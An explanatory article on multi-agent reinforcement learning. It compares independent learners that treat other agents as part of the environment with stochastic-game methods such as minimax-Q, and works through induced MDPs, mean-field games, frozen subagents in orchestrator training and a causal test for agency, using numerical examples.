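# Treating other agents as part of the environment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

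## What it means to count another agent as part of the environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents into one world, as in poker, a team of robots or traffic at a junction. The designer has to decide how each agent should account for the others. The simplest choice is to give every agent an algorithm made for a single learner. Each agent then encounters the others only through their effects, such as a path that is sometimes closed or a reward that sometimes fails to arrive. Researchers call this kind of agent an independent learner. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) write that each one "treats the effect of the other players as part of the environment".

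An agent loses nothing by treating other agents as part of its environment if one condition holds. That condition often fails, and it can fail in several ways that call for different remedies.

### One agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop, which Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, describe step by step. The agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent adjusts its policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and the loop starts again. The aim is a high return, meaning the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

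$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \gamma, b_0)$. $S$ is a set of states and $A$ is a set of actions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for that step. $b_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The definition assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, which is called the Markov property. It also assumes that $T$ and $R$ do not change over time.

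Garrido-Merchán's smallest example is a corridor of three cells. Each step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value $V$ of the middle cell, its expected return under the best policy, satisfies $V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, which gives about 0.976. Now suppose the agent fails to advance one time in five because a second robot steps in front of it. Every number stays the same, because the MDP includes the 0.2 probability of failure but not its cause.

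By the usual convention, a second robot counts as part of the first robot's environment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, in a passage reproduced in the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, assigns to the environment anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. That rule puts even a robot's own motors and joints in the environment, so another agent certainly belongs there too. This leaves open whether an environment with another agent in it still meets the two assumptions of an MDP.

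### Folding the other agents in

To answer that, one needs a model that has all the agents in it. Lloyd Shapley introduced one in 1953, the stochastic game, which reinforcement learning researchers also call a Markov game. It is a tuple

$$(N, S, \{A_i\}, T, \{R_i\}, \gamma, b_0)$$

in which $N$ is the set of agents and each agent $i$ has its own actions $A_i$ and its own reward function $R_i$. At every step all the agents see the state and choose at the same moment. The list of their choices is the joint action, and both the transition and every agent's reward depend on the whole list. With only one agent in $N$, the tuple is an MDP again.

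Now single out one agent, $i$, as the focal agent, and write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else. Suppose that the others' policies never change and depend only on the current state, so that $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ is the probability that they do $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. Averaging over what they might do removes their actions from both functions:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

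$$\bar R_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}, s')$$

The result is a single-agent problem, called the induced MDP, with the original states, the focal agent's own actions and these two averaged functions.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that for any policy of the focal agent, even one that uses its whole history of states and actions, the induced MDP and the full game assign exactly the same probability to every sequence of states and focal actions, and give the same expected return. The other agents' choices depend only on the current state, so the probability of each next state in the full game, given the current state and the focal agent's action, is $T_i$. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these one-step probabilities and the focal agent's action probabilities, all of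 which are the same in the induced MDP and the full game.

Yorulmaz and colleagues note that the agreement extends to Q-values, the long-run rewards to expect from taking a given action in a given state. A lemma in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), for a setting in which players receive correlated recommendations, implies that a player deviating against fixed partners gains nothing by randomizing or remembering the past. Some best deviation is deterministic and depends only on the current state and stage.

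In a minimal example with a single state, two agents repeatedly choose one of two actions. Both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they differ. If the partner picks its first action with probability 0.8, the focal agent's first action has an expected reward of $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ per round, and its second has an expected reward of 2. The actual reward in any round is still either 10 or 0. The induced MDP keeps only the average, which is enough for an agent that maximizes expected return but not for one that cares about risk. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always playing the first action has an expected return of $8 / (1 - 0.9) = 80$.

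If the partner's probability shifts to 0.3, the first action is now worth 3 and the second 7, so the second becomes the best choice. If the focal agent keeps its old policy, its return drops from 80 to 30, even though the rules of the game are the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes this effect in general terms, noting that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the objective environment stay the same. This is called nonstationarity, a change over time in the transitions or rewards that an agent faces, here because other agents change their policies. Nonstationarity does not always change which action is best. If the partner had shifted only to 0.6, the two actions would be worth 6 and 4, and the old policy would still be the right one.

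### Four kinds of partner

The exact result assumes that the partner's behavior is fixed and depends only on the current state. Partners differ in which of these conditions they satisfy, and the matching game illustrates the differences.

If a partner plays its first action with probability 0.8 whatever happens, the focal agent can treat it like a loaded coin. The partner's randomness is not a problem, because an MDP can include chance. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, conclude that when the other agents are not learning and simply follow a stochastic policy, "single-agent learning algorithms suffice". A scripted video game opponent or a neural network that is no longer being trained may be such a partner, provided it reacts only to the state.

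A partner can also follow a fixed rule that depends on a history the focal agent does not see. Suppose it plays its first action with probability 0.8 on odd rounds and 0.3 on even ones, keeping count privately. The one-state MDP is then wrong even though neither agent is learning. Over many rounds the partner picks its first action 55 percent of the time, so a focal agent without memory does best by always playing the first action, which earns an average of 5.5 a round. If it knew whether the round was odd or even, it could switch actions accordingly and average 7.5. Garrido-Merchán gives the general fix, which is to add the partner's memory to the state. If the focal agent can observe that memory, the result is an ordinary MDP. If it cannot, the result is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to infer the hidden part from experience. In this example, a focal agent that kept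 its own count could eventually work out the pattern, because it can tell from each reward what the partner just did.

Learning breaks the model in a different way, by changing the partner's policy over time. Suppose the partner trains with other agents between sessions, and its probability of choosing a given action drifts from 0.8 to 0.3 for reasons unconnected with the focal agent. Each session has a valid induced MDP, but a different one each time. Malenfant describes this as a sequence of induced MDPs generated by a joint game that never changes, and bounds how fast the sequence can move. Between one session and the next, the focal agent's expected reward for any action changes by at most twice the largest possible reward times the total variation distance between the partner's old and new policies (for two actions, the change in the probability of either one). A move from 0.8 to 0.3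 is a distance of 0.5, so with a largest reward of 10 the bound is 10, while the true change, from 8 to 3, is 5. If the partner learns slowly, the induced MDP therefore changes slowly, but old experience still misleads. Garrido-Merchán points out that a replay buffer, the store of past steps from which many algorithms go on learning, holds data from a joint policy that no longer exists. The focal agent here may or may not keep up with the drift, but its own actions do not alter it.

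Averaging over a partner's behavior can mislead an agent when the partner responds to what that agent does. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, earning 10 if they match and 0 if they don't, and the partner always copies the focal agent's previous action. While the focal agent explores by choosing at random, it sees the partner play each action half the time, so it values both actions at 5. But repeating either action would earn 10 every round from the second onward. The average leaves out the fact that the partner's next action depends on the focal agent's current one.

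Copying is a fixed rule whose input the focal agent can observe, so adding that input to the state again corrects the model. Garrido-Merchán works this out for tit-for-tat, the same copying rule applied to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the player it exploits gets nothing. If the focal agent models its partner as a coin that cooperates with probability $q$, it values cooperating at $3q$ and defecting at $4q + 1$, so it defects for every $q$. If the state instead records the focal agent's last move, the ranking depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.8$, permanent cooperation returns 15.0, alternating between the two moves returns 13.9, and permanent defection, the result of using the coin model, returns only 9.0.

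No repair that small is available when the partner is a learner that trains on the focal agent's behavior. The state is then missing everything that determines how the partner will update, including its parameters, data and learning rule, and the focal agent typically sees none of it. Each of the focal agent's actions also affects both the rewards it collects from the current partner and how the partner will change. In Garrido-Merchán's treatment of an agent that moves before a learning partner, the gradient of the agent's reward has one term for each effect, and an ordinary learner follows only the term for current rewards.

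A learner faces an ordinary MDP if its partner's policy is fixed and reacts only to the current state. With other kinds of partner, it does not, unless we enlarge the state. These exceptions are common. Whenever two independent learners train together, each faces a partner that learns and responds to it, so the original state does not give either of them an exact MDP.

### Best responses and equilibria

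A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against the other agents' given policies. This is the same as an optimal policy of the induced MDP. An independent learner whose partners have fixed policies is therefore learning a best response, even though its algorithm does not explicitly represent the partners.

When every agent is free to change its policy, the corresponding notion is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. The matching game has three: both agents always play their first action, both always play their second, or each tosses a fair coin. The first two yield 10 a round and coin-tossing yields 5 on average, but coin-tossing is still an equilibrium because neither action does better than the other against a fair coin. Reaching an equilibrium therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents do well. *On the complexity of computing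 Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts that Shapley proved equilibria in stationary policies exist when two players have exactly opposed interests, and that Fink extended the result to many players with arbitrary rewards. These results don't show that learning agents will reach an equilibrium.

Two variations on the stochastic game are common. Under partial observation, each agent receives only its own view of the state, so predicting the others would require knowing histories it has never seen. With a shared team reward, every agent receives the same reward, so there is a best joint policy to aim for, but no agent can easily tell whose action produced the reward.

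### Three answers

Researchers deal with the changing behavior of other agents in three main ways. Some still treat the other agents as part of the environment, which lets them use any single-agent method. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as treating the others as one more source of unmodeled noise. Others represent all the agents explicitly, as a stochastic game does, at least during training. This can take a lot of computation, since ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, by the count in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A third group has each agent predict how the others will learn and take that into account when it acts. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort the field's algorithms into five categories, which range from ignoring the other agents to reasoning about how they reason, but most of the debate is between these three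 approaches.

Five questions divide them. Does learning stabilize when every agent treats all the others as part of the environment? Does ignoring teammates reduce performance on a task with a shared reward? How do independent learners affect each other when their interests conflict? Do the policies they learn still work with new partners, including people? And since an AI system's actions can alter a person's habits and wishes, does treating that person as part of the environment give the system a reason to alter them?

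## The case for counting other agents as environment

In the early 1990s nearly all work on reinforcement learning involved a single agent. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that single-agent methods extend "straightforwardly" to several agents if the agents are all independent, and then measured what independent agents lose by not cooperating. Tan's agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a small grid. Each hunter could move up, down, left or right, and perceived only the relative position of the nearest prey in sight. It received a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move.

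Each hunter ran Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm that keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after every step. For agent $i$ the correction is

$$Q_i(s, a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(s, a_i) + \alpha \left[ r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s', b) - Q_i(s, a_i) \right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation as agent $i$ perceives it, $a_i$ is the action it took, $r_i$ is the reward it received, and $s'$ is the situation that followed. The term in brackets is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the value the agent expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no later rewards, an agent that expected 5 and received 10 raises its estimate to 5.5.

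The formula has no term for the other agents' actions, policies, rewards or number. Those agents affect the table only through $r_i$ and $s'$. If their policies are fixed and depend only on $s$, this is ordinary Q-learning on the induced MDP. The table then converges to the correct Q-values, provided the agent keeps trying every action and lowers $\alpha$ slowly enough.

Tan found that when each hunter could catch prey alone, independent hunters eventually performed as well as hunters that pooled their policies or passed each other records of successful hunts, although the cooperating hunters learned faster. When both hunters were short-sighted, sharing what they saw made training worse, because a scout could not stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

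The result reversed when a capture required two hunters at once. Independent hunters often chased different prey and failed, and their performance kept fluctuating. Hunters that could also see each other learned more slowly at first because they had more situations to learn about, but they eventually performed much better. The same was true even with only one prey on the grid, where heading straight for it might seem enough.

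Tan's explanation was that independent hunters could not tell a nearby partner from a distant one. A designer can remove this limit on perception without changing the algorithm. The hunters that saw each other ran the same update as before, with the partner's position added to $s$, so by the definition used here they were still independent learners. A defender of independent learning can therefore accept Tan's last result and reply that the agents needed a better view of their environment, which includes the partner.

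### When ignoring others is appropriate

The names "independent learner" and "joint-action learner" come from Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Their joint-action learner stores a value for every joint action and predicts each partner's next action from how often that partner has chosen each action in the past. Claus and Boutilier write that independent learning is appropriate if an agent is unaware of the others, cannot identify their actions, or has no reason to believe that they are acting strategically.

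Any one of these conditions is enough, but they support different conclusions. An agent that is unaware of its partners, or cannot see what they do, cannot learn about joint actions. Independent learning is then the best it can do with its information, but it may still fail, because an unseen partner may also be learning. The condition about strategy concerns the partners themselves, since a partner that doesn't adjust to the focal agent is much closer to a fixed part of the world. Its strategy can still change for other reasons, which is why Claus and Boutilier add that simple Q-learning can succeed if each agent's strategy eventually settles.

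Claus and Boutilier's analysis also suggests that ignoring a partner's actions may hurt performance less than one would expect. In the matching game, a joint-action learner records values of 10, 0, 0 and 10 for the four joint actions. If its partner plays the first action 80 percent of the time, the learner weights these values by its estimate of the partner's behavior and gets 8 for its own first action and 2 for its second. An independent learner gets 8 and 2 directly by averaging its rewards. Claus and Boutilier point out that both learners base their choices on more or less the same numbers, which helps explain why the joint-action learners in their experiments did only slightly better.

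The extra information becomes useful when the partner changes. Suppose the partner's probability drops to 0.3. The joint-action learner's four stored values remain correct, so it only has to revise its estimate of the partner, which it can do every round, whichever action it takes. The independent learner has to relearn the values themselves. Its estimate for the first action falls from 8 toward 3, but its estimate for the second stays at 2 until it tries that action. An agent that seldom explores may keep choosing the worse action for a long time.

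### Information, algorithms and cost

Many agents cannot observe what the others did. A trader sees prices and its own profits, and a delivery robot sees that an aisle is blocked. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field by Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), describes independent learning as the extreme case, in which an agent observes only its own action and reward. Methods that train all the agents together usually assume a central controller that collects everyone's observations, actions and rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that many applications have no such controller, apart from those with an easily accessible simulator, such as video games and robotics. Agents with competing interests also have little reason to disclose their rewards or policies to a central controller.

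Independent learning also lets a designer use any single-agent algorithm, such as Q-learning or PPO, which adjusts a policy directly and limits how far it moves in each update. Applied to each agent separately, PPO becomes independent PPO, or IPPO, which has performed about as well as methods designed for teams on some cooperative benchmarks. Designers can also adopt improvements to single-agent methods immediately. However, they lose the single-agent convergence proofs, which assume a stationary environment. Zhang and colleagues say that independent learners may fail to converge in theory but can still perform satisfactorily in practice.

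The savings in memory and data are the easiest advantage to quantify. With ten agents and five actions each, a tabular joint-action learner needs 9,765,625 entries per state, one for each joint action. Ten independent learners need five entries each, or 50 in all. Adding an eleventh agent raises that total to 55 and the joint table to 48,828,125. The agents must also gather data to fill the joint table. At a thousand joint actions a second, ten agents would need about 2.7 hours to try each one once in a single state.

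Observing other agents' positions also makes a learner's table grow exponentially with the number of agents observed. One of Tan's hunters with a visual range of two cells can see the prey in any of 25 places or not at all, which makes 26 situations and, with four moves, 104 table entries. Tracking one partner in the same way raises the total to 2,704 entries, and tracking two raises it to 70,304. This growth weakens the reply that independent hunters only needed a better view of their partners.

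These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of independent learning, because few modern systems use tables. Neural networks can generalize to joint actions that they have never tried, and some methods assume that the team's value splits into parts that each depend on only a few agents. An independent learner also still faces some of the complexity, because its nine teammates' choices make its reward vary from one step to the next, and it has to average over that variation.

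### Large populations

When there are very many agents, each one may have so little influence that the rest can be treated as a stable aggregate. Suppose a trip on a main road takes 20 minutes plus 30 minutes times the fraction of drivers who use it. With 10 drivers, each one who joins the road raises that fraction by a tenth and adds 3 minutes to everyone's trip. With 1,000 drivers, the same choice adds only 0.03 minutes, or just under two seconds, so a driver can ignore its own effect on the traffic.

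Large groups are also steadier. If every driver independently takes the main road with probability 0.5, the fraction on it typically varies by about 16 percentage points from day to day with 10 drivers, but by only 1.6 points with 1,000. This depends on the drivers choosing independently. If all 1,000 follow the same navigation app, they may switch roads together, in which case the group's size doesn't reduce the variation.

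A mean-field game is the mathematical version of this idea. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Population-Size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games*, start from a game with $N$ interchangeable agents and define the fraction of them in each state $s$ at time $t$:

$$z_t(s) = \frac{n_t(s)}{N}$$

Here $n_t(s)$ is the number of agents in state $s$ at that time, so each agent contributes $1/N$ to the fraction for its own state. An agent's reward and next state depend on its own state, its own action and these fractions, but not on which agent is in which state. In a mean-field game, $N$ goes to infinity, and a distribution $\mu_t$, the mean field, replaces all agents except one representative agent. The representative agent's actions cannot alter $\mu_t$. For a given sequence of mean fields, the agent's problem is an MDP with the time step added to the state.

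A policy is an equilibrium of the game if it is a best response to the mean field that arises when every agent follows it. Suppose drivers can also use a back road that always takes 35 minutes. At equilibrium, half of them use the main road, where the trip then takes $20 + 30 \times 0.5 = 35$ minutes, so nobody gains by switching.

Learners may not find that equilibrium. If 30 percent of drivers use the main road one day, it takes 29 minutes, and every driver's best response is to take it the next day. It then takes 50 minutes, so on the third day they all avoid it. Each driver's own choice hardly matters, but together they keep changing the conditions that each of them is trying to learn. The nonstationarity that arises when everyone learns at once therefore remains in a large population, even though no partner responds to the focal agent in particular.

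Li and colleagues summarize two kinds of result for finite populations. As $N$ grows, the actual distribution of agents approaches the mean field, and when $N$ is large enough, an equilibrium of the mean-field game is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. The proofs typically require that a small change in the distribution produce only a small change in rewards and transitions. A committee vote that one member can swing violates this condition.

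Agents can treat other agents as part of the environment, but they may also need to know how many there are. Li and colleagues tested policies in a simulation that matches taxis with passengers, where several hundred taxis may be working at rush hour and only a handful at midnight. A policy trained for one number of taxis did badly with other numbers. Training a single policy on data from many population sizes also failed when the policy was not told the size. They fixed this by giving the policy the number of agents as an input and also using that number to generate the policy's network weights.

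### Freezing the partners

A designer who controls the training of all the agents can train one agent while keeping the others' policies fixed. If those fixed policies depend only on the state, the induced MDP is exact again. The agents can also take turns learning in this way, and some convergence proofs depend on such phases.

Developers of language models have adopted the same idea. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a Moonshot AI model that can work as an orchestrator. It divides a task into parts, creates subagents (other language model instances) and gives each of them a part, for instance searching the web. Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run from fixed checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved partway through training. The team treats their outputs as "environmental observations", which the orchestrator receives in the same way as search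 results.

The Kimi Team give two reasons for not training the orchestrator and subagents together. One is credit assignment, which means working out which decisions deserve the reward. Whether the final answer is right or wrong does not show which subagents did their jobs. With the subagents frozen, the reward adjusts only how the orchestrator divides and delegates the work. The other reason is that joint training is unstable. In *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, Moonshot AI compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the subagents to players, and warns that a team falls into chaos if all its players change tactics at once.

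Freezing the subagents did not by itself teach the orchestrator to use them well. The Kimi Team trained it with a reward made of three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tended to settle into working alone. The middle term rewards completed subtasks, which discourages the orchestrator from creating dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do. The last term scores the result of the whole task. Over the course of training, the team reduces the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that only the result counts.

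The orchestrator's MDP therefore changes during training, because the reward shifts as the weights fall and the team starts with small subagents before moving to larger ones. These changes follow the designers' plan, though, and no subagent adapts to what the orchestrator has learned. Freezing the subagents makes them stationary, but the orchestrator still cannot see everything that produced an answer. Moonshot AI says that the subagents keep their own working notes and report only key conclusions.

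The Kimi Team report that the swarm finished broad search tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its score for finding the right items, which penalizes both omissions and errors, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 percent. These figures support delegation, but because the comparison is with an agent working alone, we can't tell from them whether freezing the subagents works better than training them along with the orchestrator. With joint training, subagents might also learn to follow this particular orchestrator's instructions better, which frozen ones cannot do.

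Moonshot AI kept the design for Kimi K2.6, which was released in April 2026 and directs up to 300 subagents. *Agent Swarm*, its help page for the later K3 version, names the same training method. It is hard to say how many other companies do this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other public industrial system whose developers explicitly disclosed training an orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

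Research systems often freeze the main model and train its helpers. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of ways to adapt such systems, covers subagents that learn to search, build a memory or plan for a frozen model. In one such system, QAgent, a subagent gathers documents that a frozen model uses to answer a question. In the second stage of training, the subagent's reward is 1 if the frozen model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The frozen model therefore affects QAgent's subagent through its reward, while frozen models affect Kimi's orchestrator mainly through what it observes next. The formula for the induced MDP allows both, since it averages the other agents' behavior into the transitions and the rewards.

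Some of these projects may freeze the other agents because they cannot train them. The survey describes a search subagent trained around either Qwen2.5-14B, which has open weights, or Anthropic's Claude. Outside researchers can query Claude but cannot retrain it, so for them it is a fixed part of the environment.

### A learning partner as a process with hidden state

Defenders of the single-agent view also make a more ambitious argument that covers partners that keep learning. A learning partner changes its policy, but usually by a fixed rule. If the state includes everything the rule uses, such as the partner's current estimates, stored data and learning rate, then the partner is a fixed process. The focal agent cannot see most of this, so its problem is a partially observable MDP. Claus and Boutilier make the related observation that both of their learners are special cases of a partially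 observable model.

The reply works completely in small cases. Suppose the partner in the matching game is a Q-learner with one estimate for each of its two actions. The focal agent can tell from each reward what the partner just did, and the partner received the same reward. If the focal agent also knows the partner's initial estimates and learning rate, it can calculate the partner's current estimates after every round. Adding these to the state restores an ordinary MDP, even though the partner never stops learning.

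So single-agent theory can still apply when a partner is learning. An agent with memory, such as one with a recurrent neural network that carries information forward from past steps, can in principle track how its partner is changing. But this doesn't justify the plain independent update, which uses the original state $s$ and treats two encounters with it as equivalent even if the partner has learned a great deal between them.

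The enlarged problem is also usually far too big to solve. If the partner's two estimates run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, there are 10,201 possible hidden states. A partner with a 104-entry table, like one of Tan's hunters, has about $10^{208}$ at the same precision, and a neural network has vastly more. Experience of these states is also scarce, because outside a simulator the focal agent usually encounters a given partner's early, untrained state only once and cannot go back to try something else. If the partner is building a similar model of the focal agent, each agent's hidden state also includes its model of the other.

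A good solution to the enlarged problem would also differ considerably from ordinary independent learning. The state would include the partner's estimates, which the focal agent's actions would affect. An agent that maximized its long-run return would therefore choose some actions for what they teach the partner, and accept a lower reward now if the partner's later behavior made up for it.

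## The case for representing every agent: stochastic games and centralized training

An agent that treats a learning partner as a process with hidden state has to infer the partner's estimates and learning rule from what it observes. The alternative is to model the partner from the start as a second decision-maker with its own actions and rewards. An induced MDP represents only the partner's current behavior, while a stochastic game also represents the other actions the partner could take and what it would gain from them.

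### Shapley's recursion

Stochastic games predate the MDP. Shapley introduced them in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Attia and Oliu-Barton, in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018), call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. Michael Littman, who later brought the model to reinforcement learning, points out in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that MDPs date from 1957 and are a restricted kind of stochastic game.

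In Shapley's original version, there are two players, and whatever one wins the other loses. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, works through the proof and notes that every pair of moves has some chance of ending the game. If that chance is always 0.1, it has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

Shapley built on John von Neumann's theorem about games with a single round. If both players can randomize, each such game has a value. One player can secure at least that much on average whatever the other does, and the other can make sure of paying no more. Shapley treated every position as a single-round game in which the stakes are the immediate payment plus the value of the position that comes next:

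$$V(s) = \operatorname{val}_{a,o}\left[ R(s,a,o) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a,o)\, V(s') \right]$$

Here $a$ is one player's action, $o$ is the opponent's, and $\operatorname{val}$ is von Neumann's value of the table with one entry for each pair of actions.

$V$ appears on both sides of the equation, but we can find it by repeated guessing. We start with any values, solve the single-round game at each position, and use the results as the next guesses. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses always approach the same answer. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, 22 passes cut the error to less than a tenth of its original size. Once we know $V$, playing each single-round game optimally gives both players their equilibrium policies. If the opponent has just one action, $\operatorname{val}$ becomes an ordinary maximum and the equation is the one for an MDP.

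### Minimax-Q

Shapley's method requires knowing every payment and transition probability. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman showed how an agent could learn from experience instead. He objected to what he called the "solipsistic view" of the MDP, in which other agents can only be part of the environment and must therefore have fixed behavior.

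Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, stores a value $Q(s,a,o)$ for each combination of state, own action and opponent's action, so it has to observe what the opponent did. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a,o) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

It then takes all the entries for $s$ as the payoff table of a single-round game and finds the action probabilities $\pi$ with the best worst case:

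$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o)$$

Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints, solves this step. The resulting probabilities become the agent's policy in $s$. The new $V(s)$ enters the correction the next time play moves into $s$ from another state, so values spread backward from the goals to the positions that lead to them.

Suppose that in one state a striker faces a goalkeeper and has learned these values:

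| | Keeper guards left | Keeper guards right |
|---|---|---|
| Striker shoots left | 0 | 10 |
| Striker shoots right | 5 | 0 |

If the striker shoots left with probability $p$, it earns $5(1-p)$ on average against a keeper guarding left and $10p$ against one guarding right. The smaller of these two averages is largest when they are equal, at $p = 1/3$, so the state's value is 3.33. Suppose a pass that leads to this state has a stored value of 1 and earns no reward. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, its value rises to $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 3.33 = 1.2$.

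An independent learner's value table does not include the keeper's action. If the keeper guards left 80 percent of the time, the learner values a left shot at 2 and a right shot at 4, so it always shoots right. That is the best response to this keeper, and its average return of 4 beats the 3.33 that minimax-Q guarantees. But a keeper that learns will soon guard right every time, and the independent striker's return will fall to zero until the striker relearns.

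Littman tested the two kinds of learner on a simple soccer game with a four-by-five grid. Each player could move in four directions or stand still, and a player with the ball lost it by running into the other. Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, froze them, and played each one against a random opponent, a hand-written one, and a challenger trained specifically to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

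| Learner and training opponent | Against random | Against hand-written | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, another minimax-Q learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, another Q-learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

An optimal policy would win half its games against any challenger. The minimax-Q policies won fewer, so minimax-Q had not finished learning. Still, the policies from ordinary Q-learning never scored against their challengers. One Q-learning policy did best against the hand-written opponent, and Littman attributes this to a defense it found by luck.

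The zeros are weaker evidence against independent learning than they look. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defense. An independent learner that adjusts its action probabilities directly, as PPO does, could have learned to randomize. The policies were also frozen, so they could not adapt to their challengers. Littman later agreed that separating training from testing was awkward, but defended the aim of producing a policy that is hard to exploit even after it stops learning. He also warned in the 1994 paper that a devious opponent could steer a continually adapting agent into a bad policy and then exploit it.

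### Choosing a value for the next state

*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) presents the independent and joint-action updates side by side. An independent learner values the next state by the best of its own actions there. A joint-action learner has a value for every combination of the agents' actions, so its own best action depends on what the others will do. Even with this extra information, it needs a further rule to reduce those values to a single value for the next state.

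Minimax-Q evaluates the agent's policies against the opponent's most damaging action. Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners weight the table's entries by how often the partner has chosen each action. A later algorithm, Nash-Q, computes a Nash equilibrium of the table and uses its value. Each rule depends on an assumption about how the other agents will behave. So does independent learning, because averaging past rewards makes sense only if the others keep behaving roughly as they have.

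As in the matching game, a joint-action learner can change its assumption about the others without relearning the payoffs. This advantage is smaller in longer games because the stored values also depend on assumptions about later play.

### Which systems count as agents

To represent every decision-maker, a modeler has to recognize them. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test: a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently, provided it could learn about the change. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent by this test, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, since it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider.

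Some systems pass the test for agency only if the process that created them counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an installed thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as one. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. By this test, the frozen subagents in Kimi's swarm are not agents, but the orchestrator together with its training is.

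The test gives a principled reason for representing other learners. Suppose the partner in the matching game plays the first action 80 percent of the time, and a designer raises the reward for matching on the second action from 10 to 50. A focal agent that keeps its old average of the partner's behavior now values its second action at $0.2 \times 50 = 10$. But a partner that is an agent will respond to the new reward too, and once both have switched to the second action, they earn 50 a round. The focal agent cannot predict this from the old average, because it includes only the partner's past actions, not its rewards.

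Kenton and colleagues' test does not pick out exactly the partners that independent learners handle badly. A tit-for-tat player fails the test because it would keep copying its partner's last move regardless of the payoff, but a learner that models its moves as random and unaffected by the learner's own actions will choose badly. Conversely, an agent that passes the test but has settled on a steady policy can safely be treated as part of the environment until something changes its incentives.

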